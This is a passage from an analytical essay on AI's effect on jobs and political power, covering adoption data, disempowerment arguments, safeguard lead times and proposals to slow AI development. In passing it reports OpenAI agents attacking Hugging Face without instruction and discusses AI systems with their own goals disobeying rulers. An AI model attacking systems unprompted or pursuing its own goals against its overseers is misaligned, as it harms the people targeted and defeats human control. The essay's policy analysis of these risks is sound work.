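The available data cover three different questions: whether firms use AI, whether it has taken over tasks, and whether people have lost jobs as a result. There are good figures mainly on the first question.

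The US Census Bureau's survey of firms found that about 18% used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026, so the odds that a firm uses AI grew at about 46% a year. If that continues, half of firms will use it by late 2029 and 78% by spring 2033. Electric motors took twenty years to go from 25% to 78% of factory power, so on this measure AI is spreading about three times as fast. But the projection is sensitive to small errors in the survey. If the true figure for November was 19%, half of firms would not be using AI until early 2031. The two measures also differ. A firm counts as a user even if one employee occasionally drafts letters with AI, while the figures for motors are the share of factory power they supplied.

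Large companies are further ahead. In "The state of AI in 2026", the consultancy McKinsey reported in August that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, and it resembles the years when manufacturers put motors on old shafts. Machines could still have taken over many tasks without raising profits, because competing firms that all cut their costs may have to pass the savings on to customers.

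Radiology shows that heavy use of AI need not reduce the number of jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reports that he has since withdrawn his forecast, and that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has hired 55% more radiologists since 2016 and now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology. One growing hospital can't show what AI did to the profession as a whole, but its experience is consistent with AI taking over some tasks while doctors do the rest and demand for scans rises.

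The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among young people. In "No Widespread Displacement...", an August 2026 update of their work, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Such a gap need not reduce total employment much. If people of that age make up 8% of an occupation, a 19% shortfall among them lowers its total employment by only about 1.5%.

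A gap between groups may also have causes other than AI. Technology companies, which employ many young people in exposed jobs, had hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back after interest rates rose in 2022. But employers who expect AI to do beginners' work might well stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone, as AT&T did with its young operators. Total employment would then fall slowly. An occupation that stopped hiring and lost 5% of its staff each year through retirement and resignation would still have 77% of them after five years.

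## Would people whose work had lost its value still have the power to protect themselves?

If employers adopt AI slowly, people have longer to prepare, but their work could still end up worth less than it costs to support them, as happened to horses. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought people could avoid the fate of horses even then, because people can own capital, vote and revolt. To protect people, these abilities would have to remain effective once employers, governments and armies no longer needed human labour.

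### Capital

People own all the private wealth in capitalist countries, either directly or through pension funds. A share in a company pays its owner the same dividend whether or not her work is still needed. But most people own very little. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that the poorer half of every known society has generally owned little more than 5% of its wealth. They also cite an estimate by the bank Credit Suisse that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014.

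Suppose labour's share of income falls to 5%, and the poorer half of the population owns 5% of the capital. Their capital would bring them 4.75% of national income. Per person, that is less than a tenth of the average income, so the economy would have to grow more than tenfold before their income from capital matched today's average income. Many people in the poorer half own no capital. Most people who build up capital save it from their wages, so anyone who had none when wages collapsed would need an inheritance or help from the government.

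Brynjolfsson and McAfee suggest the Alaska Permanent Fund as a model for sharing the income from machines. Alaskans voted for it by two to one in 1976. It receives part of the state's oil revenue and pays a yearly dividend to nearly all residents, whether or not they work. In 2014 the dividend was $1,884, or about $36 a week. But even this income depends on political power, because Alaska's politicians decide how much to pay out. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

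### The argument that votes depend on work

People in democracies keep their votes when they lose their jobs. But several writers on AI argue that ordinary people won the vote, and have kept it, largely because the powerful needed their labour, taxes and military service.

Garfinkel (2021), a researcher on AI governance, argues in *Is democracy a fad?* that two centuries of progress are weak evidence that democracy will last. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Some ancient Greek states were also close to democratic for about two centuries, but they did not stay that way.

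To explain why democracy spread, Garfinkel draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that elites give in to it when they fear revolt more than they fear what voters will do. Landowners had a lot to fear from voters, because farmland is easy to confiscate and divide. Factory owners had less to fear, because a car factory is hard to divide and they could threaten to build the next one abroad. They also benefited when taxes paid for schools that educated their workers. Industrialisation also made revolt more dangerous for elites, because crowds could form more easily in cities, mass armies gave commoners weapons, and unrest did more damage to an economy with long supply chains.

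A simplified example with invented numbers shows how automation could reverse this. Suppose elites would earn 100 a year under a dictatorship, and voters currently tax away 30 of that. Overthrowing democracy would cost the elites the equivalent of 50 a year in strikes, mutinies and unrest, so they don't try. If machines did the work and policed the streets, that cost might fall to 10, and people living on welfare payments might vote to raise the tax to 60. Garfinkel expects both changes. He thinks voters would demand more redistribution because incomes would be more unequal and plainly unrelated to merit, and because taxes would do less damage to production.

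Garfinkel is writing about the next several centuries, and he warns that theories of democratisation are very hard to confirm. He estimates that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, there is about a four in five chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies. One reader replied that nobody had counted how many trends continued after lasting two centuries, and suggested staying closer to even odds until someone did. Garfinkel agreed that such a count would be useful.

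*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose political power without anyone planning a coup. As AI takes over work, people earn less and pay less tax. Governments get more of their money from AI companies, so they gain less from keeping citizens educated and productive. Strikes stop working because employers have machines that can do the same jobs. Armies and police forces need fewer recruits, so governments have less reason to worry about angering recruits' families, and there are fewer soldiers who could refuse an order. AI surveillance could also help governments stop protests before they grow. Elections might continue, but governments would lose less by ignoring voters.

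Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution could make this worse. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on a government that no longer depends on them.

### What oil and mineral wealth does to governments

Some countries already get much of their money from sources other than their citizens' work, such as oil, and Drago and Laine (2025) base their argument in *The Intelligence Curse* on these countries. Drago and Laine think governments and companies look after ordinary people because they benefit from doing so or because those people can threaten their power. A government that lives on oil revenue gains little from educating its citizens, and they expect one that lives on AI revenue to gain even less. Even an oil state needs people to extract the oil and to run the army and the ministries, and its oil eventually runs out.

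Richard Auty coined the term "resource curse" in 1993 for the tendency of resource-rich countries to do badly. Krugman calls the idea familiar but controversial, and outcomes vary enormously between countries. Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining. Norway has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a national fund, over $300,000 per person. In Congo, nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue for signs of the curse, but that measure barely distinguishes Norway from Congo.

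Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for today's established democracies, which would also have their institutions in place before the new wealth arrived. But Drago and Laine reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway, and that freedom declined worldwide in 2024 for the nineteenth year in a row.

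Dictatorships also vary. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under one ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI, lists Oman among the oil states where most citizens live in abject poverty, but these figures make that hard to believe.

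The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, explain such differences by the threat of revolt. Rulers who feared an uprising, as in Oman, built welfare states, while rulers who felt safe kept the money. This supports the idea that people need leverage, but also shows that they can have it when the government doesn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that this leverage would last, because rulers can withdraw concessions, and AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless.

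The most detailed reply, *Liberalism Forever* by the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2026), argues that the comparison with oil states rests on a misreading of the theory behind it. Hazem Beblawi, one of the theory's founders, limited it to countries that live on money from abroad and need only a few citizens to collect that money. A government that taxed AI companies at home would still depend on their owners, who could refuse to pay or shut down production.

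But that would give power to the owners, and if there were only a few of them, everyone else would gain nothing from it. Goldstein and Salib answer that redistribution would itself spread ownership. Even if one company owned all the AI, they think voters could easily tax or seize it, because its owners would have so few votes. This assumes that the government would still obey voters, which Garfinkel doubts. He also expects AI wealth to be easy to redistribute, but he thinks this would give elites a reason to turn against democracy.

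Norway is good evidence that a democracy can survive a large income that doesn't come from its citizens' work. But it doesn't show whether people could still protect themselves if their work lost its value, because most Norwegian adults have jobs and the government gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil. No country, rich in oil or otherwise, has ever been able to do without its people's work altogether.

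### Governments that could not collect the money

Both sides assume that governments could tax the profits from AI, but countries that buy AI from abroad may not be able to. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models this problem for Britain. In the model, most of the lasting profit from automation goes to whoever owns the AI technology. British companies pay licence fees to use it and deduct them from their taxable profits, so ordinary corporation tax collects almost nothing. A tax on AI revenue, or on the fees as they leave the country, would work better.

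*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) contains a similar warning for the European Union. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income from wages to capital, which governments tax more lightly. Budget deficits grow if spending on public services rises with income. They shrink by 1.5% of output if governments hold services at their present level, unless foreigners own all the new capital. The model leaves out job losses, which would reduce tax revenue further and increase spending on benefits.

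Importing countries could therefore face almost the opposite of the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because their governments might still want to help citizens but lack the money. Goldstein and Salib's answer would not help much, because British voters can't seize a company in California.

### Did people get the vote because they were needed?

Workers gain power from their labour only when they can withhold it, as the Pacific dockworkers could and the handloom weavers mostly could not. Being needed is not enough by itself. Horses were indispensable for centuries and never had power. Slave owners used force because the labour of enslaved people was so valuable to them.

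The Black Death of the fourteenth century killed so many people that labour became scarce across much of Europe. This gave landlords more reason both to compete for workers and to coerce them, and what happened to workers depended heavily on politics. In England the scarcity helped to end serfdom, but in the following centuries many landlords in eastern Europe tied peasants to the land more tightly.

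The evidence that people gain political power when armies need them is mixed too. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine describe how scarce bronze weapons let a small elite in chariots dominate the battlefield, until cheaper iron made it possible to arm many foot soldiers. Power then spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918, near the end of a war that had depended on mass conscription. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. But New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without needing them as soldiers, and Prussia conscripted men for about a century while giving wealthier taxpayers much more weight in elections.

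People may also keep the vote after the reason they got it no longer applies. The United States ended the draft in 1973 without taking the vote away from anyone. But its army is still made up of people, so this doesn't show what would happen if machines replaced soldiers.

Unions are a more direct test of whether workers' economic power protects democracy. Ahlquist and Ntounias consider unions important in building and defending several democracies in the twentieth century. But in *Labor Unions Are Not the "Bulwark of Democracy"* (2026), they examined eleven cases since 2000 in which democracy weakened, and found that unions did not play a key role in resisting the decline in any of them. Some major unions gave in to the government or even worked with it. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, parties hostile to democracy do no better or worse where more workers belong to unions.

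Governments in all eleven cases still needed workers, but that was not enough to protect democracy. This suggests that strikes have already lost much of their value as a defence, and that something else now supports democracy in the countries where it is secure. Even so, democracy could be less safe if nobody needed workers at all.

Wealth and competition between parties might still protect people whose work had lost its value. *Why Democracies Survive* draws on evidence from 1920 to 2019 and concludes that high levels of economic development sustain democracy, and that party competition, once established, is hard for even determined demagogues to stop. In most cases where democracy weakened, it survived. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimates from historical data that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States is extremely low. But most rich countries in such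 data became rich through their people's work, so the data can't separate the effect of wealth from the effect of needing workers.

Party competition could survive automation more easily than universal suffrage could. Politicians accept defeat partly because they hope to win next time, and they can hope for that whether or not voters have jobs. This gives rival elites a reason to keep holding elections, but not the same reason to let everyone vote. Britain, for example, had contested elections long before most men could vote.

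### Revolt

The last difference Brynjolfsson and McAfee give between people and horses is that people would not accept irrelevance as quietly. Jedlička (2026) makes a similar point against Kulveit and colleagues in *Why do we need social singularity?*, arguing that they describe feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as protest and organised resistance. He points to the Luddites and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which English farm workers destroyed threshing machines. He thinks workers who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organising than these earlier protesters, since many are highly skilled.

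Jedlička's examples suggest that resistance is likely but not very effective. He accepts that the direct effects of these uprisings were often short-lived, and in 1812 the soldiers the government sent against the Luddites obeyed orders. He also cites the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. They could pressure the studios because the studios still needed their scripts. He expects resistance to meet opposition too, since people whose jobs depend on AI companies could join the owners in defending the industry.

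Goldstein and Salib think new technology might make citizens more dangerous to governments, for example by making powerful weapons cheap. They also suggest that AI systems with goals of their own might not reliably obey a dictator. Either could restrain a ruler, but both would also endanger ordinary people.

### People who already live without working

Pensioners are the largest group of adults who keep their rights and an income without working. Many own homes or have savings, and they have enough votes to punish a government that cuts their pensions. Workers also have reasons to support pensioners, since workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners paid into the system for decades, so most people think they have earned what they get.

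Some of this would still apply if nobody worked. Goldstein and Salib argue that people who had lost their jobs would be far stronger politically than a poor minority is today, because nearly everyone would want redistribution. Politicians who need a majority to stay in power can't win one by doing favours for a few friends, so they have to offer something to almost everybody.

The belief that people have earned their income might be harder to pass on. The first generation to lose its work could point to a lifetime of contributions, but its grandchildren could not. Contributions aren't essential, since people with severe disabilities who have never been able to work have civil rights and public support in many democracies. But they are a small group, and supporting them costs much less than supporting a whole population would.

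Pensioners and disabled people live in societies that need most other adults. The soldiers, police officers and tax officials who keep the state running are often their children or neighbours. So these groups are good evidence that a person can be safe without being useful to anyone powerful, but weaker evidence that everyone could be safe if nobody were useful to the powerful.

### What this means for timing

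If Garfinkel, Kulveit and Drago are right, people have to secure their interests while others still need them. *Position* proposes that governments pass taxes on AI before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The right time to act could be hard to recognise, because wages could keep rising until machines can do nearly everything, as in Korinek and Suh's model. People would then have the most bargaining power while they were doing well and the warnings were least convincing.

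Goldstein and Salib argue that voters don't need to know the best policy in advance, because they can see when things are going badly and vote the government out. If this is right, people would not need to act early and could respond to the effects AI actually had instead of guessing at them. Waiting would still hurt those who lost their income before help came, but the mistake would be reversible.

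People could also lose their sources of power at different times. AI could replace most office workers, and make their strikes useless, years before machines could replace soldiers. Voters could still correct mistakes during those years if human soldiers who might refuse an illegal order are enough to protect elections. But if elections also depend on workers' ability to strike, people would have to act before AI replaced most office workers.

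## When would safeguards have to be in place?

If people have to secure safeguards while others still need their work, they need to know how long safeguards take. A safeguard arrives late if its lead time is longer than the warning time, or if people start on it too long after the first sign. Let *W* be the warning time, *L* the lead time, and *s* the number of years between the first clear sign of displacement and the start of work on a safeguard. Then:

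lateness = s + L − W

The latest safe start, counted from the first clear sign of harm, is s = W − L, where W is the warning time between that sign and serious harm, and L is the lead time needed to get the safeguard ready. If people start earlier than s, the safeguard is ready before serious harm begins. If the lead time is longer than the warning time, s is negative, and people have to start before there is any clear sign.

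### Thirty-six years or six months

By 1960, 36 years after the Farmall tractor of 1924, nearly nine in ten American farm horses were gone. Counting all 36 years as warning time is generous, because half the horses were already gone by about 1943. In Jones's example, Claude needed only six months to take over most of the questions people used to ask him.

The table gives the lead times of some real safeguards. The last column is for a case in which people had six months' warning and started work at the first sign.

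| Safeguard | First step and effect | Lead time | With six months' warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pandemic payments | March to April 2020 | about a month | in time |
| Outside evaluators at Anthropic | September to autumn 2026 | one to three months | in time |
| Pacific dockworkers' agreement | 1957 to 1960 | 3 years | 2½ years late |
| Alaska's oil dividend | vote in 1976, first payment in 1982 | 6 years | 5½ years late |
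| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 to December 2027 and August 2028 | 6½ to 7¼ years | 6 to 7 years late |

With 36 years' warning, even the slowest of these would have been ready more than 28 years early.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" that the EU had postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which lengthened the lead time by at least a year.

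Neither warning time is a forecast of how much warning human workers would get, and most employers would take longer than Anthropic did. With five years' warning, the dockworkers' agreement would have come in time, but the AI Act's duties would have come about two years late.

Lead times also depend on what a government has ready. The pandemic payments were quick because the harm was obvious and the tax authorities already had many people's bank details. Governments can also act quickly when they already have the legal powers. In 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with American export controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But warning doesn't guarantee a response. The handloom weavers' decline lasted decades, and Parliament still refused them a minimum wage.

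### Collingridge's dilemma

Starting before there is a clear sign means designing a safeguard for effects nobody has seen. David Collingridge, a professor at the University of Aston, described this problem in 1980. Equitable Growth's *In-use and emerging technologies* quotes his argument that people can't foresee the need for change while change is easy, and that by the time they see the need, change has become expensive, difficult and slow. He gave the example of cars in 1908, when it would have been easy to change how people designed and used them, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution.

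The two halves of the dilemma have the same cause. A new technology is easy to change because it has not yet settled into products, businesses and habits. But the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the technology's effects become visible only as it settles. The Commission ran into the first half of the dilemma with the AI Act, which it drafted before ChatGPT existed, mainly to regulate particular uses of AI. Lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations.

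In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that in 2023 and 2024 his company suspected AI would become dangerous but didn't know in what form. Detailed rules could have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks, so Anthropic supported laws that required AI developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In 2026, after the company's Mythos Preview model had shown how much damage AI could do to computer security, he called for mandatory testing and for government power to block unsafe models. He also worried that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

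Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can easily reverse or correct, rather than relying on better prediction, so that they keep some control after the effects become clear. Disclosure rules meet that standard fairly well, but a scheme that gives every adult an income for life doesn't, because people will have planned around it.

### What it costs to be early

Supporters of early action argue that rules come too late once a technology is entrenched. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog critical of this view, quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who preferred "upstream" control to regulation after something major has gone wrong. Amodei thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law. Another reason to protect workers early is that they may later lose the bargaining power they need to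 get a safeguard.

The case for waiting is that early safeguards can be wrong or unnecessary. The signatories of the 1964 letter to President Johnson wanted a guaranteed income, but the trend they feared did not appear. A guaranteed income would have cost the government a great deal, though many poor families would have benefited. False alarms also make the next warning less credible. And an early safeguard may not last. The Pacific dockworkers gave up their guaranteed weekly pay in 1966, just before their hours began to fall.

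Whether to act early depends on what is at stake on each side. If acting costs *C*, being late does avoidable harm *H*, and *p* is the chance that the safeguard will be needed before a late one would be ready, acting early is worthwhile when:

p > C/H

Someone can reasonably favour preparing safeguards and oppose slowing AI down on the same evidence, because a slowdown could cost far more. Suppose, to use invented figures, that being late would do $200 billion of harm. Preparing a payment system for $2 billion is then worthwhile if the chance of needing it exceeds 1%. A slowdown that cost $100 billion in delayed benefits would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 50%.

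Slowing AI development could delay large benefits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before a cure arrived, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, even a one-year delay would lead to many preventable deaths. He still argues for slowing down because he thinks the dangers of going too fast are greater.

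### Which signs would give warning?

Employment would be a poor alarm, as it was for farm horses and telephone operators. Some other measures would probably move sooner.

The most direct measure is the cost of machine work of a given quality. Suppose a person writes a report for $200 and 95% of her reports are usable, so each usable report costs $211. An AI system writes one for $5, but only 70% are usable and someone has to spend $150 checking each one. Each usable report from the system therefore costs $221, and the person keeps the work. If the system becomes reliable enough for customers to accept its reports unchecked, the cost drops to little more than $5. The price of the software alone would not show this change, so the measure has to include the cost of checking and correcting.

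Vacancies for beginners are the nearest equivalent to the breeding of colts, which collapsed about twenty years before half the farm horses had gone. But firms also stop recruiting in recessions, just as breeders cut back in the slump of the 1890s. Distinguishing the effect of AI from a recession would require comparing vacancies for beginners in jobs that AI can do with those in jobs it can't, for long enough to rule out a slump in one industry.

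The labour share changes more slowly and is harder to interpret. If it fell by half a percentage point a year, it would take ten years to go from 60% to 55%, and economists would probably disagree about how to measure it for much of that time. It can also fall while pay rises. It would therefore be a bad trigger for emergency help, but it is useful for decisions about ownership because it directly reflects who is getting the gains.

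The range of work that machines do unaided is the best guide to whether AI is becoming a general substitute. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, described the Remote Labor Index, which tries to measure this range using real computer-based projects from fields such as architecture, game development and product design. An AI agent succeeds only if it completes the whole project. When the index came out in late 2025, the most capable agent completed 2.5% of the projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that score is useful only as a baseline. A rise spread across many professions would be more worrying than the same average rise concentrated in one or two, because displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move into.

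Waiting for two signs instead of one reduces false alarms but misses more real cases. Suppose each sign appears in 80% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 20% of other cases, and the two are independent. A government that waits for both gets false alarms in only 4% of other cases, but catches only 64% of real ones. If it acts on either, it catches 96% of real cases but gets false alarms in 36% of the others. It makes sense to begin cheap preparations when either sign appears, and to wait for both before starting expensive programmes. Real signs are less independent, since a recession could set off several at once.

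### Measures that wait for a sign

A government can agree on a safeguard in advance and let it take effect only when a specified sign appears. The political argument, which is the slowest part, is then settled before the sign appears. If a payment scheme takes five years to agree and one to build, a government that has done both in advance may need only weeks to start paying people.

The United States has had such a measure since 1970. The federal government and the states pay extra weeks of unemployment benefits when unemployment in a state is high enough. Under the standard rule, at least 5% of workers covered by unemployment insurance must be claiming benefits, and that rate must be at least 120% of its average in the same weeks of the previous two years. States can choose looser rules.

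The standard rule works for recessions but could miss slow displacement. If the unemployment rate rose by a tenth every year, it would always be about 115% of the average for the previous two years. It could double from 5% to 10% in a little over seven years without triggering any payments. A measure meant for AI would need a trigger based on the level of unemployment or lost income as well as on how fast it was rising.

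Governments also have to be willing to honour the trigger. The EU postponed obligations that already had dates in law, and a legislature could just as easily suspend a payment when it came due. A trigger tied to published statistics is harder to dispute than one that requires a minister to declare an emergency, but governments can change how they compile statistics.

Conditions can also determine when a restriction ends. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and controllably, and there was strong public support. This puts the burden of proof on developers, while a measure triggered by harm leaves it with the people who might be harmed.

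### Income, ownership and political guarantees

Anthropic published a policy framework for job losses alongside Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the framework proposed wage insurance, tax incentives, capital accounts and a wider safety net. These proposals suit different stages of displacement.

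Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job. If it covers half, a worker who goes from $60,000 to $40,000 receives $10,000 a year. This helps while there are other jobs, but not when no employer will hire the person, so it protects against displacement rather than obsolescence. Tax incentives for firms that keep their staff would only delay the loss, like cutting the horses' oats in Leontief's example, and Amodei presents them as a way to gain time. For large and permanent losses, he suggests long-term income support such as a universal basic income, funded by taxes on AI companies or on capital gains.

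Income support can therefore wait for warning signs, provided the law, the funding and a way of paying people are ready. Wider ownership has to start earlier because savings take time to grow. Suppose a government puts $1,000 a year into an account for each person and the accounts earn 5% a year after inflation. After ten years, each account holds about $12,600 and yields $630 a year. After thirty years, it holds $66,400 and yields $3,300. Higher returns in an AI boom would help, but a ten-year-old account would still not pay enough to live on. A government that needed faster results would have to transfer existing shares to the public or tax their owners, which is quicker in principle but much harder politically.

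Political guarantees have to come first if Garfinkel and Kulveit and colleagues are right that people's political power depends on others needing them. A trigger would be of little use, since the people in charge could ignore it once they no longer depended on anyone else. Amodei proposes that fully autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human officers, because professional soldiers are more likely than machines to refuse an illegal order. Such rules need to be in force before armies can do without most of their soldiers. Armies may reach that point after AI has replaced office workers, but governments could buy these weapons well before any warning appeared in unemployment figures.

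### Slowing AI down

The remaining option is to gain more time to put safeguards in place. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. They argued that society might need a way to gain time and that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fortune called the wording careful and slightly vague, but the request makes sense as an attempt to prepare in advance, so that a slowdown could start sooner if it became necessary.

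Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that OpenAI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being instructed to. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. He thought even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then.

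He wants more time mostly because of concerns about the control and misuse of AI, and it would do less for jobs. If a safeguard takes seven years to put in place and the warning time is six months, two extra years would still leave it four and a half years late. The extra years would be enough only if governments had already done most of the work.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation on 30 November that included a speed limit on AI improving itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*, the law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait of its own and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

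A fixed wait slows development most when progress is fastest. Suppose a model takes 120 days to build and then helps build the next one. A 14-day wait makes each cycle 12% longer, and a 90-day wait makes it 75% longer. If AI cut the building time to 10 days, a company with no wait could build 36 generations a year, compared with 15 under the 14-day rule and fewer than four under the 90-day rule. The real effect would be smaller, because developers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

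Critics doubt the plan is strong enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi supports much of it but sees no clear way to stop a company from gaming its risk reports. He also says evaluators have not received the full access companies promised. Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Texas congressman Greg Casar have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Amodei opposes even a pause, partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

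The Trump administration rejects a slowdown for a similar reason. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that the president sees AI as a contest with China that America can win only with minimal regulation, and that he and his allies call the warnings overblown or self-serving. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that in September he said "negative forces" were predicting things that won't happen. At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called AI "almost completely good" but said it has some bad elements that need careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) quotes him as opposing any "globalist regulation", which would leave room for strict American rules, while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "robust regulation",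 which would not.

Besides the export controls, however, Trump's administration has arranged a voluntary accord with AI companies and a hotline with China for reporting incidents. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" that also includes the vice-president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). These arrangements could shorten the time needed to put later rules in place if the president changed his mind.

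ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. This weakens competition with China as an argument against a modest slowdown. But a two-year delay is longer than either estimate of the gap, so China would have to slow down a lot too.

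### Choosing without knowing the date

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades. The table subtracts seven years, roughly the lead time of the AI Act, from some forecasts made in 2026. The first two rows use the dates that the forecasting site Metaculus listed in July for a weaker and a stronger definition of AGI. The others come from the Forecasting Research Institute's "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines", published in June. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of prediction.

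| Forecast | Expected date | Latest start if harm comes with AGI | Latest start if harm comes ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | 2028 | 2021 | 2031 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 2032 | 2025 | 2035 |
| Superforecasters | 2047 | 2040 | 2050 |
| Experts | 2050 | 2043 | 2053 |

Part of the gap comes from definitions. The institute asked about AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and its dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute says recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Amodei wrote in mid-2026 that a year or two more of the same progress would probably produce AI he calls "powerful", but he sells AI and has an interest in people believing this forecast.

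These dates are also midpoints, so a government that started at the latest date in the table would have roughly an even chance of being late. Anyone who wants better odds has to plan for a date earlier than the one they think most likely. The last two columns matter as much as the choice of forecaster, because ten years of slow adoption would move a deadline from the past to years in the future. AI could also put many people out of work without meeting anyone's definition of AGI.

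Some choices make sense whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2050. Better statistics on vacancies and on the work AI does unaided are cheap to collect, and they become more valuable as the record grows longer. A payment system that can reach every adult would be useful even in an ordinary recession. The case for rules on autonomous weapons doesn't depend on when AGI arrives. Small capital accounts would do little for people who lost their work in 2030, but they would be worth having by 2050. Starting them now would cost much less than a full basic income.

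A full basic income is harder to justify under both forecasts. If obsolescence is thirty years away, taxpayers would spend those years supporting many people who could earn a living, so the policy is better suited to a trigger. A long pause in AI development has the same weakness, since it would give up benefits for decades to prevent a danger that might not be close. The waiting period between models is easier to justify. If AI contributes little to its own development, companies lose little by waiting 90 days before using each new model for that work, and if it contributes a lot, the wait gives people outside those companies more time to respond.
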